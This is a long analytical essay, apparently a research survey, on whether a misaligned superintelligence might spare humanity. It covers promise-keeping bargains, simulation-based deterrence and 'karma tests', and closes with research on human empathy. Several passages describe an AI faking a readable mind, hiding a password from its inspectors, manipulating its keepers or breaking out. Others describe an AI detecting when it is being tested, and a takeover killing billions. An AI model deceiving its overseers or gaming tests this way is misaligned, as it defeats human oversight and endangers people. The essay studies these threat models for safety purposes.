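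He thinks humans are likely to be the rock. Suppose they have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and will release it if it promises them half the universe. They can't fully understand its mind, but it seems to be the kind that keeps promises, so they give it a 50% chance of keeping this one. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, which sounds better than whatever the next company's AI will offer, so they let it out. An AI that planned to betray them would have looked the same and been released just as easily, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that kept its promise.

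Honesty is the better policy only if humans are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. An honest AI would have a good reason to make its mind readable, but a treacherous one has an even stronger reason to make its mind look readable, and it is much better at this than its inspectors are at catching it. Soares suggests that it could hide something like a password in a part of its mind that humans don't understand. An alien superintelligence would find the password and see that the AI keeps its word to anyone able to find it. The AI could then betray humans without losing the aliens' trust.

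Soares adds several other obstacles:

- The humans would need to specify what they want done with their half, in terms that the AI's own planning uses, or they might get vaguely human-shaped heaps of paperclips.
- The AI might bargain with the next AI in line. If humans demand half, it can offer a staple maximiser a quarter of the universe in return for three quarters, and let the humans release that one instead.
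- The decision may belong to a bureaucracy that will release the AI anyway because a competitor is close behind.

He thinks the AI would most likely simply manipulate its keepers or break out. If humans understood an AI well enough to verify its promise, they could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place.

One critic accepts this reasoning when the AI would have to give up half the universe, but not when it would give up only the share humans need to survive, somewhere between a millionth and a trillionth. The arithmetic partly supports the critic. An AI that has to give up only a billionth of the universe does better by being honest if humans are even slightly more than a billionth likelier, in relative terms, to release an honest AI than a treacherous one.

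Soares answers by considering an AI asked to give up a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. To refuse even that, the AI would have to be almost certain that the humans' decision didn't depend on its own, with evidence about as strong as a coin landing heads 80 times in a row. He thinks a superintelligence could get that evidence by studying what its inspectors checked, perhaps with scans of their brains, and seeing that they had looked in the wrong place. To refuse to give up a billionth of the universe, it would need evidence only as strong as 30 heads in a row. His view is plausible if the inspectors learned nothing, but if they learned something, more study would only confirm it, so a lot depends on how well people can tell what an AI is thinking by then.

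Threats wouldn't help much either. Humans might vow to make a treacherous AI suffer in whatever worlds they still controlled, but Soares expects the AI to ignore the vow, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. Schwarz thinks refusing to give in can be foolish. He says you should pay a blackmailer who could ruin you if the demand is for $1, it happens only once, and nobody will ever learn how you responded. An AI that agreed with Schwarz would be easier to threaten. It would also have no reason to keep a bargain with humans once it was free, unless it had found a way to bind itself beforehand.

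### How much should an agent ignore?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that his one remaining hope was that a fully developed updateless theory might require an agent to reason as if it didn't yet know which agent it was. He said he hadn't thought about this much and that it could be crazy. He quoted Christiano, who thinks an agent clearly should commit to something like updateless reasoning from now on, but doesn't know how far back it should go. It might go back to when it first thought about these arguments, or to when it didn't know its own values, or even basic arithmetic.

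What humans could hope for depends on what a paperclip maximiser would be willing to ignore.

| What the AI ignores | What it still wants | What might protect humans |
|---|---|---|
| How a coin fell | Paperclips | They would have paid it on the other result |
| Whether it is strong or weak | Paperclips | A stronger agent's mercy depends on the AI's |
| Mathematical facts it could check | Paperclips | They would have paid it if the facts were different |
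| Its own values | Whatever it might have wanted | It might have had human values |

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers a case where the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact. Omega computes the millionth digit of pi. The digit is odd, so Omega gives a paperclip maximiser control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, a staple maximiser would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maximiser asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap, since half a chance of 10²⁰ is ten billion times better than half a chance of 10¹⁰.

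The paperclip maximiser can check the digit. A universe in which the digit is even was never possible, so nobody there could have returned the favour. In the discussion of the problem, one participant argued that a winner who knows it has won should keep everything, then changed position more than once and admitted to being confused. Another defended the swap by imagining an AI that must write its successor's program before it can compute the digit. That AI would accept the bet, so it would write a program that pays. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes the same incentive to write a program that pays even when shown a proof that it has lost. Schwarz's complaint about impossible suppositions also applies, since in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement.

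Reasoning as if one didn't yet know one's own values would do much more for humans, but it is harder to see why an AI would do it. An AI that commits itself today to updateless reasoning expects to gain by its present goals, because it doesn't yet know which bargains it will face. But it already knows that it wants paperclips, and ignoring that would mean fewer of them, so it would presumably refuse for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

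The timing of the commitment could therefore matter. If an AI adopted updateless reasoning while it was still weak and didn't know whether it or humans would end up in control, it could expect more paperclips from a policy of sharing, as in the coin example. It would still need to believe that humans would keep their side of the bargain, but only for an AI that kept its own. An AI that first considered the matter after winning would be in the position of Nesov's player, who hears about the game after the toss.

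It is also unclear whether competition would favour AIs that pay in such cases. DiGiovanni argues that it favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them well, and that a causal decision theorist can acquire such dispositions by making commitments in advance. An agent that pays Omega in a game that really happens only once, with no chance to commit beforehand, just loses $100. A commenter replied that an agent would have gained by committing early to pay in every case of this kind. DiGiovanni answered that this commitment is worth making only where it causes others to act differently. He also cites work showing that some reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by rewarding it, produce causal decision theorists in problems like Newcomb's.

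An agent that ignores what it knows can even become harsher. DiGiovanni compares two updateless bargainers to drivers in a game of Chicken, who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If each bargainer refuses to consider the other's demands, to avoid being exploited, both may demand too much and crash.

Another commenter told Ngo that he shared the intuition about not knowing which agent one is, but saw no reason an AI would need this more compassionate theory to take over the world. Groups of agents that held the theory might outcompete other groups, but a single AI that had already won would have no competitors. Ngo disagreed slightly, because Soares expects AIs to become far more coherent than people, and nobody knows where that process would stop. He conceded that humans have come fairly close to being able to remake the universe without any such theory, and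 considered this a strong argument against his own hope.

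## Could the chance of being in a simulation make it spare humans?

An AI that has taken over the world has little left to fear from humans if that world is real. But if it might be in a simulation run on a computer owned by someone who likes humans, it could lose everything by killing everyone. Unlike an updateless bargain, this argument doesn't require the AI to ignore anything it knows, only to be unsure whether its world is real.

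### Nelson's threat

In 2007, Rolf Nelson posted the argument to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which most minds like ours live in simulations unless nearly all advanced civilisations die out or lose interest in simulating their ancestors. Nelson observed that people read this and go on living as before, but he thought an AI might take it seriously.

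In his main example, Alice can build a friendly AI, but Bob would build a dangerous one by mistake. Nobody knows which of them is competent, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate the AI Bob would have built, show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won, and switch it off unless it leaves people reasonably free.

Bob's AI therefore sees the same things whether it is real or simulated. Nelson gives it a payoff of 1 for taking everything and 0.999 for leaving people alone. If *q* is its chance of being in Alice's simulation, its options are worth:

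- Take everything: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0 = 1 − *q*
- Leave people alone: 0.999

It should leave people alone whenever *q* is above one in a thousand, and the coin toss suggests something closer to one in two.

The philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument in 2004 about a human villain. Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. He can't rule out that he is the duplicate, so Elga concluded that he should surrender, though Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with this.

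Not everyone would give in to a simulator's threats. One reader of Nelson's proposal said his answer would be "Bring on the torture!", because his simulated copies would gladly suffer to help the original win. Another suggested that an AI could alter itself before it first looked at the world so that it couldn't understand such threats. That would protect it only from simulators who gave up on AIs that couldn't understand them.

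Nelson listed several other ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought of the argument, its makers might have programmed it to be certain that its world was real, or its goal might refer only to things outside any simulation. He thought people would have to be pretty lucky for the plan to work, but that it might still be worth trying.

Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own position as an observer. He pointed out that the simulator needn't exist, because merely suspecting that there is one might restrain an AI better than physical barriers would. *Message to Any Future AI* tells a future AI that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, nested inside an unknown number of other simulations. If so, an AI that broke out of one simulation would still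 have reason to behave.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) replaces the threat with an offer. If humanity somewhere builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and goes on to control a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants it to use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations should be good enough to fool an AI that has just become clever enough to take over. If computers can't run simulations that good, humanity could set aside real planets, put fake stars around them, and wait for life to evolve and build AIs there.

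When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building a rival AI, otherwise leave humans unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, provided it doesn't torture anyone. If it fails, it gets at most a server to run on.

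Suppose the AI wants paperclips and values every planet equally. If *p* is its chance of being in such a simulation, sparing Earth brings it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one with probability 1 − *p*. It gains on average when

10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11.

So a chance of just over 9% is enough. With a reward of 100 planets, a chance of about 1% would be enough.

Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that wanted only to survive, because it would be easier to bargain with. Such an AI would have little use for an extra planet and a lot to lose from a shutdown.

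| What the AI does in the simulation | Its chance of survival afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hands power to a new AI that shares human values and will protect the old one | 100% |
| Keeps power and leaves humans alone | 50% |
| Harms humans needlessly | At most 25% |

Suppose such an AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated. In the real world, it would be certain to survive if it kept power and would have a 99% chance if it handed power over. Its overall chance of survival is then 99.5% if it hands power over, 75% if it keeps power and spares humans, and at most 62.5% if it harms them.

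Under Matolcsi's plan, people in worlds where things went well would give up real planets to save people in worlds where they didn't. He says this involves no clever trick, despite his title. He considers it a form of acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate both benefit because each acts on its prediction of how the other will decide. He published mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans intend to give up planets for this.

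### Does the number of simulations matter?

The chance of being in a simulation depends on how often humans succeed and how many simulations they then run. Suppose humans end up in control of a share *s* of worlds, misaligned AIs control the rest, and the humans who win run *k* simulations per world. A newly victorious AI's chance of being in one of them is

*p* = *sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*).

If humans win half the time and run two simulations each, this comes to two thirds. Putting the formula into the condition for sparing Earth gives

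10*k* > (1 − *s*)/*s*.

The left-hand side is the total number of planets that each successful civilisation gives away. If humans win half the time, this total must be more than one planet. If they win one time in a hundred, it must be more than 99, and if they win one time in a million, more than about a million. A million simulations with a prize of ten planets each give the AI the same incentive as one simulation with a prize of ten million planets.

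While arguing with Matolcsi, Soares came to a similar view. He thinks that if an AI cares about the outside world, its decision will depend on the size of the reward, not on how many of its copies are in simulations. Matolcsi agrees that an ideal reasoner would see it this way, but he would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons more like people do and is swayed by the thought that it is *probably* in one.

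The same arithmetic helps answer a commenter who warned that "two can play this game." An AI that has won could run simulations to convince younger AIs that nobody will reward them for mercy. Suppose humans win one world in a hundred and run 1,000 simulations there, and the AIs that win the other 99 worlds run 100 each. A young AI's chance of being in a human-run simulation drops from 91% to 9%. But AIs that spare Earth still gain 10,000 planets and lose 99 across the hundred worlds, because they get nothing in the AI-run simulations whether or not they spare Earth. To change the incentive, the hostile AIs would have to offer larger prizes for killing everyone, and Matolcsi doubts that an AI that wants every planet for paperclips would offer more than people who badly want to save Earth.

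He is less sure about an AI that wants only its own survival. Such an AI might take over the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and let every copy live forever. He says he doesn't know how to reason about this. Nelson had worried about something similar.

The reward also has to make up for any delay that sparing humans causes. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay permanently puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. Matolcsi raises this to at most a hundred-millionth to allow for aliens who might claim territory first, and he thinks people could easily contribute around a ten-millionth to the reward. By the formula, a total reward of that size would make up for a year's delay only if humans won at least one world in eleven. With Ord's figure, they would need to win only about one in 500. The offer therefore fails much more easily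 if sparing humans delays the AI than if the AI loses only a planet.

### What if almost nobody wins?

Soares's first objection is that successful civilisations may be too rare to reward an AI for sparing humans. He distinguishes a person's uncertainty about whether humanity will succeed from the share of worlds in which it does. Someone who hasn't checked whether a large number is prime may put the chance at 50%, but the number is either prime in every world or prime in none. If making AI safe is far beyond people like us, humanity will fail in nearly all the branches of reality that start from the present.

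He imagines that humanity is 75 lucky coin tosses away from success. Losing worlds would then outnumber winning ones by 2⁷⁵ to one, or about 4 × 10²², roughly the number of stars a civilisation could ever reach. Even if the winners gave away everything they had, they would struggle to provide one star for each losing world. He uses 75 to mark the point where they can no longer do so, not to estimate humanity's odds, though he guesses that people alive at the very end of a doomed world would have even worse odds.

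Matolcsi replies that the simulators could have split off from us as long as 200 years ago, or could descend from any civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea. He also suggests simulating civilisations that are less organised than the real ones, so that an AI that had beaten a badly run humanity would have to suspect that better-run ones exist. The simulators could also tamper with the AI's thinking to make it underestimate how often humans succeed, though he isn't sure that would be ethical.

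He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's own career counts against such long odds. Suppose Soares's work lowers the risk of disaster by only one in ten billion. A chance event before he was born could have given his parents a different child, so that event would change humanity's odds by one in ten billion, which is nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi says that if chance events mattered as little as the objection requires, Soares would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

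Soares agreed that a few decades of different births could well change the outcome. He doubts that changes could do so in the last weeks, months or perhaps years, when the people who would be rescued are already alive. Survivors whose history split from ours that late would care most about us, but there may be almost none of them. Survivors whose history split from ours long ago may be more common, but they would have far more doomed populations to consider and no special attachment to ours.

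Greenblatt hopes that aliens would help too, as members of a kind of insurance pool in which civilisations that succeed rescue ones that fail. Soares worked out what this might provide. Suppose each successful civilisation spends a millionth of its resources on rescues, one in a thousand succeeds, and the AIs charge a thousand times extra for distance and inconvenience. That leaves

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²,

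or a trillionth of the universe for each failed civilisation, which would be plenty. But he suspects that the members would tend to fail together, as houses on one flood plain do, and that other buyers would outbid them. Greenblatt guesses that evolved creatures keep control of about half of all resources, in which case the pool would be rich. Neither figure rests on any evidence from actual civilisations, and the disagreement probably can't be settled without some.

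### Could the simulators get it right?

Soares's earlier objection that the winners wouldn't know what the other AI had wanted hardly applies in a simulation. The simulators can watch the AI until they learn what it wants, then reward it with planets to turn into that.

In Soares's subtler version, the simulators have to guess which AIs might arise in the real world, and there are vastly more plausible-looking AIs than actual ones. He compares this to gas that started in one corner of a box and has long since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but nearly impossible to find one that would return to the corner if time were reversed. An AI might reason that simulators were very unlikely to pick exactly its world, and conclude that its world must be real.

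Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same difficulty. It may notice that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, but it can't tell whether such details are more likely in real worlds than in simulated ones, so they shouldn't change its estimate of the chance that it's in a simulation. He offered Soares a $100 bet on this, to be decided by judges they both trusted. While they were still working out the terms, Soares conceded that this part of his argument was wrong.

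Soares still thought the simulation was an unnecessary complication. The winners could buy conquered creatures from any AI they came across, if it had kept copies of them. He expected such sales to produce something strange more often than something nice, because the buyers might have their own uses for humans. Matolcsi would keep running simulations as well, since an AI may find no friendly neighbours to buy the creatures.

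Matolcsi insists that simulators shouldn't create anyone who won't eventually be glad to have existed. They might use actors in place of simulated humans, or give an afterlife to those who suffered. But a constantly miserable AI could infer that no decent simulator would have made it, and conclude that its world is real and that it can safely kill everyone. He accepts this loophole because closing it would mean creating miserable minds. He also accepts that the general argument should convince humans that they are probably in a simulation, though he hasn't found anything they should do differently as a result.

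### Would the winners pay?

Soares thinks the winners might prefer to keep their planets because they may find better uses for them. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree. If eight billion people each received an equal share of the universe, 80 of them could provide a hundred-millionth of it on their own. He also thinks that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't spend a billionth of the future's wealth to prevent it, should admit to caring more about the size of the future than about the children.

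Wei Dai raised the more awkward problem that nobody alive today can bind the future people who would have to keep the promise. A child may vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, but as an adult he will ignore the vow. Matolcsi thinks the adult probably would keep it if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai doubted this because people today spend money on things that matter less and less as they get richer, whereas a future utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could use every planet to create more happiness and would mind losing each one.

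Another reader pointed out that the AI doesn't need a guarantee. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the winners will reward it, they can offer twice as much, and the average reward stays the same. This works for moderate doubts, but not if all the winners come to think that rewarding the AI is a waste.

### Other simulators, other prizes

A misaligned AI might imagine simulators who want something else. Matolcsi admits that there could be so many possible simulators that the AI would give up guessing what they want and do as it pleased. He thinks this is unlikely, because a civilisation's descendants have an obvious interest in the moment that decided its fate, and humans who survived that moment would have at least as much reason to simulate it as AIs would.

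Soares also worries about competition from other AIs. A staple maximiser that had killed its own makers might offer a paperclip maximiser two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples. Human benefactors would have to beat every such offer. But the paperclip maximiser might not have to choose between the two deals, because sparing humans means giving up only Earth, and it could make the staples on another planet.

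A broader complaint is that people could promise simulations to support almost anything. One commenter joked that he could win any argument about AI by promising to run enough simulations in which he was right. Greenblatt answered that someone who cares only about the real world can still want the bargain, because if it works, the AI spares real people.

### Karma tests

All of these bargains depend on humans having some chance of winning. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to remove that requirement. A superintelligence might prove that creatures like humans always lose to their AIs, so that no human-run civilisation could exist to reward it. But it could still be wrong if someone had tampered with its sense of what counts as a proof.

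The proposal describes hypothetical simulators who edit the minds of the creatures in their simulations. They can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can stop a creature from noticing certain truths and give it false beliefs that seem to work. In one example, a cabal of old ladies rules a world by magic. Whenever the ladies try to reason about the universe from first principles, they conclude that magic must exist. If they spot an inconsistency, the simulators rewind their thoughts and edit them again.

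The old ladies believe that they hold absolute power, and that nobody stronger could exist unless mathematics were different. The simulators watch how they treat the weak. If the old ladies decide to torture someone, the simulators replace that person with an actor. After a few years, the simulators end the test. The old ladies who were merciful receive resources in the real world, while the cruel ones live as ordinary citizens and are not punished.

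A superintelligence that has heard of karma tests can't be sure it isn't in one. The author expects it to consider this a remote possibility, but still to give the weak a billionth of the universe in case it is being tested. With about 10²² stars in reach, that would be ten trillion stars.

A commenter objected that a civilisation that had already made its AIs safe would have no reason to run such tests. The author replied that any group afraid of losing a conflict completely might run them, hoping to make the winner a little less certain of its position.

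Matolcsi found the idea interesting but asked how the AI could know whom to spare. The simulators might be crystal people who can't bear to see rocks broken, or they might want the AI to create new creatures rather than protect existing ones. An AI with ordinary doubts about its world can guess that simulators of Earth probably care about humans, but an AI that also doubts logic can't rely on that kind of inference.

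The author's answer was to be kind to every weaker agent, since the universe has room for humans, octopuses and insects, and few of them would want others to suffer. Matolcsi replied that there is room only if "existing agent" means roughly what we think it means. He added that creatures from a world with different logic might not have evolved as we did, so we can't know how many of them would enjoy torture. The author then suggested a narrower test, which would reward an AI specifically for sharing with humans and mislead it only about how likely its takeover was to succeed. Matolcsi thought this might work but remained unsure whether one could even speak of "humans" in a world with different logic.

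He would start with deals between the humans and AIs that won in nearby branches of reality, those that split off after ChatGPT came out. These parties would at least understand what the others wanted. They could then gradually include others in the deals.

His objection seems right, and the size of the reward the author mentions, "a googolplex times more paperclips", makes the problem worse. Philosophers call this kind of offer Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a return so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. But another stranger could promise just as much if you keep it. An AI that takes such remote possibilities seriously has no evident reason to think that simulators who reward mercy are more common than those who reward ruthlessness.

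### Mercy for a prize

Several carmakers sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI that spares humans because it may be in a simulation has a similar incentive to find out when it can stop. It should grow more confident that its world is real as it spreads into space, since simulating a galaxy takes far more computing power than simulating a planet. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to commit early to sparing humans, and an AI fails if it tries to test whether it is in a simulation before making that commitment.

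The AI could find it hard to bind itself, because it would have to make sure that every cleverer version of itself kept the commitment. This is much like the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would give the AI as long as it needed, and he expects any sensible AI would want to solve this problem anyway before building a successor.

How the AI treated humans would depend on the rewards it expected. Matolcsi would give it the full ten planets for leaving everyone alone, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He would still give it two if it killed everyone physically but kept them running as uploads. He would deduct something for each person killed during the takeover, though he doubts that this would restrain an AI in a race for power. Such an AI would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea, but it might well bomb the United States if that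 improved its chances of controlling the universe. He endorses Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

Until such an AI binds itself to a rule against harming people, it values humans only instrumentally, and it would protect rocks just as carefully if it thought the simulators would reward it for doing so. After binding itself, it would keep protecting humans even if it became certain that nobody was watching. But it would only be following a rule, and it would not need to enjoy people's company or want their lives to go well.

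## Why do humans care about other minds at all?

Many people will help a stranger they never expect to meet again, even when nobody is watching and there is no reward. If any sufficiently intelligent mind would do the same, a superintelligence might care about humans even if nobody designed it to. But if this concern depends on something particular about human brains, an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still lack it.

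### Knowing a feeling and minding it

A skilled torturer understands what his prisoner feels and uses this to hurt him more. Psychologists call the ability to recognise another person's feelings cognitive empathy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines affective empathy as the ability to respond to those feelings appropriately. People can have either without the other. Someone may see that a colleague is distressed and offer no support, or become upset without understanding what is wrong.

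Recognising someone else's feeling can even produce the opposite feeling in us. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to making AI safe, wrote an essay called *Against empathy-by-default*. One reader describes turning a strategy game around at the last minute, imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. The reader doubts that imagining the dismay more accurately would change that reaction.

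The psychologist Daniel Batson, in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, also distinguishes feeling *as* someone feels from feeling *for* them. A passer-by can feel for an unconscious accident victim who isn't feeling anything. Eric Stocks, who has run experiments on this, reports that people who imagine themselves in a victim's place tend to catch the victim's sadness or embarrassment. But these feelings lead them to help only if they have no easier way to get relief. Those who imagine how things are for the victim are more likely to feel concern and want to help.

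### What evolution could favour

Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. A gene that makes its bearer help a sister can spread even if the bearer has fewer offspring as a result, because a full sister has a good chance of carrying a copy of it. The gene spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a full sister *r* is one half, so losing one offspring is worthwhile if she gains more than two.

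This doesn't explain kindness to strangers. The usual explanation for that is reciprocity, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge summarises in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Animals that do favours tend to get favours back, and they can form coalitions that keep out freeriders, so they may leave more offspring than purely selfish animals.

Batson thinks neither account explains why people care about a stranger's welfare for its own sake. He traces this concern to parental care. Human parents have to work out what a child needs and plan for it, so they evolved a flexible emotional concern instead of a few fixed instincts. That concern can extend to other people's children, adults and pets.

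The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that the mechanism may well have come from parental care, but that extending it to unrelated adults must still have had some advantage, or it would not have lasted. Kinship and reciprocity could supply that advantage. Batson answered that the extension could have lasted without one, as long as nothing selected strongly against it. He pointed to Sarah Hrdy's work on early humans, who shared the care and feeding of one another's children.

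Whichever of these accounts is true, people could still care about others for their own sake. Evolution may have favoured this concern because it was useful to those who had it, but a father who gets up at night for a crying baby isn't thinking about passing on his genes.

### Kayla's broken leg

If concern for strangers comes from parental care, people should feel more of it for someone who resembles a child than for someone who resembles themselves. Batson and three colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2005. They asked women at the University of Kansas to read a draft newspaper article about a student volunteer helping "Kayla" with exercises after she badly broke her leg. Versions of the article differed only in who Kayla was. The women then rated their concern for her from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

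| Who Kayla was | Average concern |
|---|---|
| A 20-year-old student at their university | 4.25 |
| A 3-year-old child | 5.42 |
| A 5-year-old dog | 5.22 |
| A 4-month-old puppy | 4.84 |

The women rated the student as the most like themselves but felt the least concern for her, which is good evidence that concern doesn't simply follow similarity. It is weaker evidence for the parental account, because the women felt less concern for the puppy than for the grown dog, even though the puppy is more like a baby. That difference may be due to chance.

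The experiment shows what triggers concern, but it can't show whether the concern is unselfish. The women might have wanted Kayla to recover because the thought of her pain upset them. La Rochefoucauld held that even the most disinterested love is "but a kind of bargain". Modern egoists can say that people help others in order to relieve their own distress, feel pleased with themselves, or avoid guilt and blame.

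Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Researchers can test it against particular egoist explanations, such as that people help only for the warm glow of helping. Mark Sibicky and colleagues offered people a way to help someone that would do good at first, and told half of them that it might do harm later. In that half, people whom the researchers had led to feel concern helped less than the rest. Someone who only wanted the warm glow would have had no reason to help less.

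An egoist can answer that the sympathetic participants expected to feel guilty about the later harm. If another experiment ruled that out, the egoist could suggest something else. Batson calls this the "open set" problem, because nobody can be sure of having considered every selfish explanation. After 35 years of such experiments, he judges the support for his hypothesis quite strong, though still provisional. That seems fair, because egoists need a more elaborate explanation each time one fails, and at some point it becomes simpler to accept that people sometimes want others to be well.

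### "Me in pain" and "you in pain"

Millidge argues that empathy follows from how mammals learn, so evolution didn't have to create it separately. On his account, the brain builds a detailed model of the world but has only a few simple basic rewards, such as food and freedom from pain. It can't experience every possible situation to learn how rewarding each is, so it learns a second model, called a reward model, that predicts the reward from the world model's description of the situation.

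The world model probably describes "me in pain" and "you in pain" in similar terms, because keeping separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would require up to twice as much storage and experience. A reward model that has learned to predict something bad from its owner's pain may therefore predict something bad from another's pain too. This is an error if the reward model is supposed to track only what is good or bad for its owner, but it makes the owner want the other's pain to stop.

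Millidge's theory predicts that some empathy is common in mammals. He cites studies in which rats became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat get electric shocks, and rats gave up food when pulling the lever for it would shock another rat. He thinks evolution and experience adjust this basic response. In one study, teenagers on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict had an initial burst of empathic brain activity for people on either side, which their brains then suppressed for the other side.

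He also predicts that people will feel more empathy for those who are more like them, since the brain should represent those people's experiences in terms closer to the ones it uses for its own. The Kansas experiment counts against this. A defender could say that empathy depends on how the brain represents Kayla, which may differ from how similar the women consciously judged her to be. But that would make it much harder to predict whom people will feel for.

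Even on Millidge's theory, not every kind of intelligence would have empathy. A machine that can look up the exact value of any situation has no reward model to make the error that produces empathy. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise its reward and would understand other minds extremely well without feeling anything for them.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes thinks the error would occur but would not last. A child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, because both are pale foods that people eat with a fork. Once the child has tasted both, loving tofu no longer affects how the child feels about feta. "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" are also similar, but only the first fills my stomach. A brain that can tell two similar-looking foods apart can surely learn that difference.

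A simple model of learning shows how fast the error could disappear. Suppose a child's reward model predicts −10 for pain, whoever is in pain. Each time a friend gets hurt and the child feels no pain, learning removes a fifth of the error. After *n* such occasions the prediction for the friend's pain is

−10 × 0.8ⁿ,

which is about −1.1 after ten occasions and −0.1 after twenty. The prediction for the child's own pain stays at −10, because every grazed knee confirms it.

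Byrnes accepts that the brain uses some of the same neurons to think about its own happiness and another person's. But a brain can have one concept of happiness and still learn that only its own happiness is rewarding, which answers Millidge's point about storage.

Some readers suggested that caring about others needs no special mechanism, because young animals depend so heavily on others that they learn to value others' welfare. Byrnes replied that people drop the lessons of childhood when their situation changes. As a boy he wasn't allowed to drive, but he drove without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. If he had cared about his parents only because he depended on them, he would have stopped caring when he could support himself.

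Byrnes would accept that the error lasts if some mechanism protects it from correction, and he says Millidge gave him roughly this answer. They therefore disagree more about how much such a mechanism explains than about whether humans need one. If Byrnes is right, learning about the world doesn't make a mind care about others, and human concern comes mostly from a part of the brain that evolved to produce it.

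### A circuit for compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes what that part might be. He locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old regions deep in the brain that also control hunger and reflexes. It would work in several steps:

1. Inborn detectors respond to a face, a voice or a way of walking and signal that another person is present. Later, merely thinking about a person can set off the same signal.
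2. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. The parts of the brain that represent feelings then settle on whatever fits the other person.
3. A predictor that has learned from one's own pleasure and pain reads this off as pleasure or pain.
4. The hypothalamus combines this with the signal that another person is present, and registers that *the other person* seems to be feeling it.

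The third step keeps the prediction from being corrected, because the predictor learns only while people are attending to their own bodies, not while it predicts someone else's feelings. In the simple model above, the child's prediction about the friend's pain would therefore stay at −10.

The hypothalamus also registers whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and how important the meeting is. Leaving out most of the detail, the resulting reward is

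friendship × importance × the other's apparent pleasure.

Friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If a close friend (+1) seems to be suffering (−2) at an important moment (3), the reward is 1 × −2 × 3 = −6, which feels bad. If an enemy (−1) seems to be suffering in the same way, the reward is +6, which feels good.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides these rewards into four streams, based on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

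| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to be pleased with you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

The same circuit also produces the desire for approval. It responds strongly when someone catches your eye or calls your name, and at that moment they are usually thinking about you, so you learn to want them to feel good *about you*. How much you want this depends heavily on how important they are to you. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

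Byrnes thinks approval also explains why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than before they noticed it. Sympathy would explain only the relief, and he attributes the extra pleasure to the thought that others would admire what they did.

### Five ways to feel nothing

Byrnes lists five ways in which a person can see or know of suffering and feel little or no sympathy:

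- They don't think about the sufferer at all.
- They think about the sufferer without seeing a person, perhaps because they are looking at a deformity or regard the sufferer as a kind of automaton.
- They see an enemy, so the suffering feels good.
- They see someone unimportant, so they feel only a little.
- They believe the sufferer is fine.

Dehumanisation usually means not seeing someone as a person, though in practice it often goes together with seeing them as an enemy. Millidge says studies of genocide typically find that mass murder requires a long period of dehumanising propaganda beforehand. He takes this as evidence that people have some natural empathy that the propaganda has to overcome.

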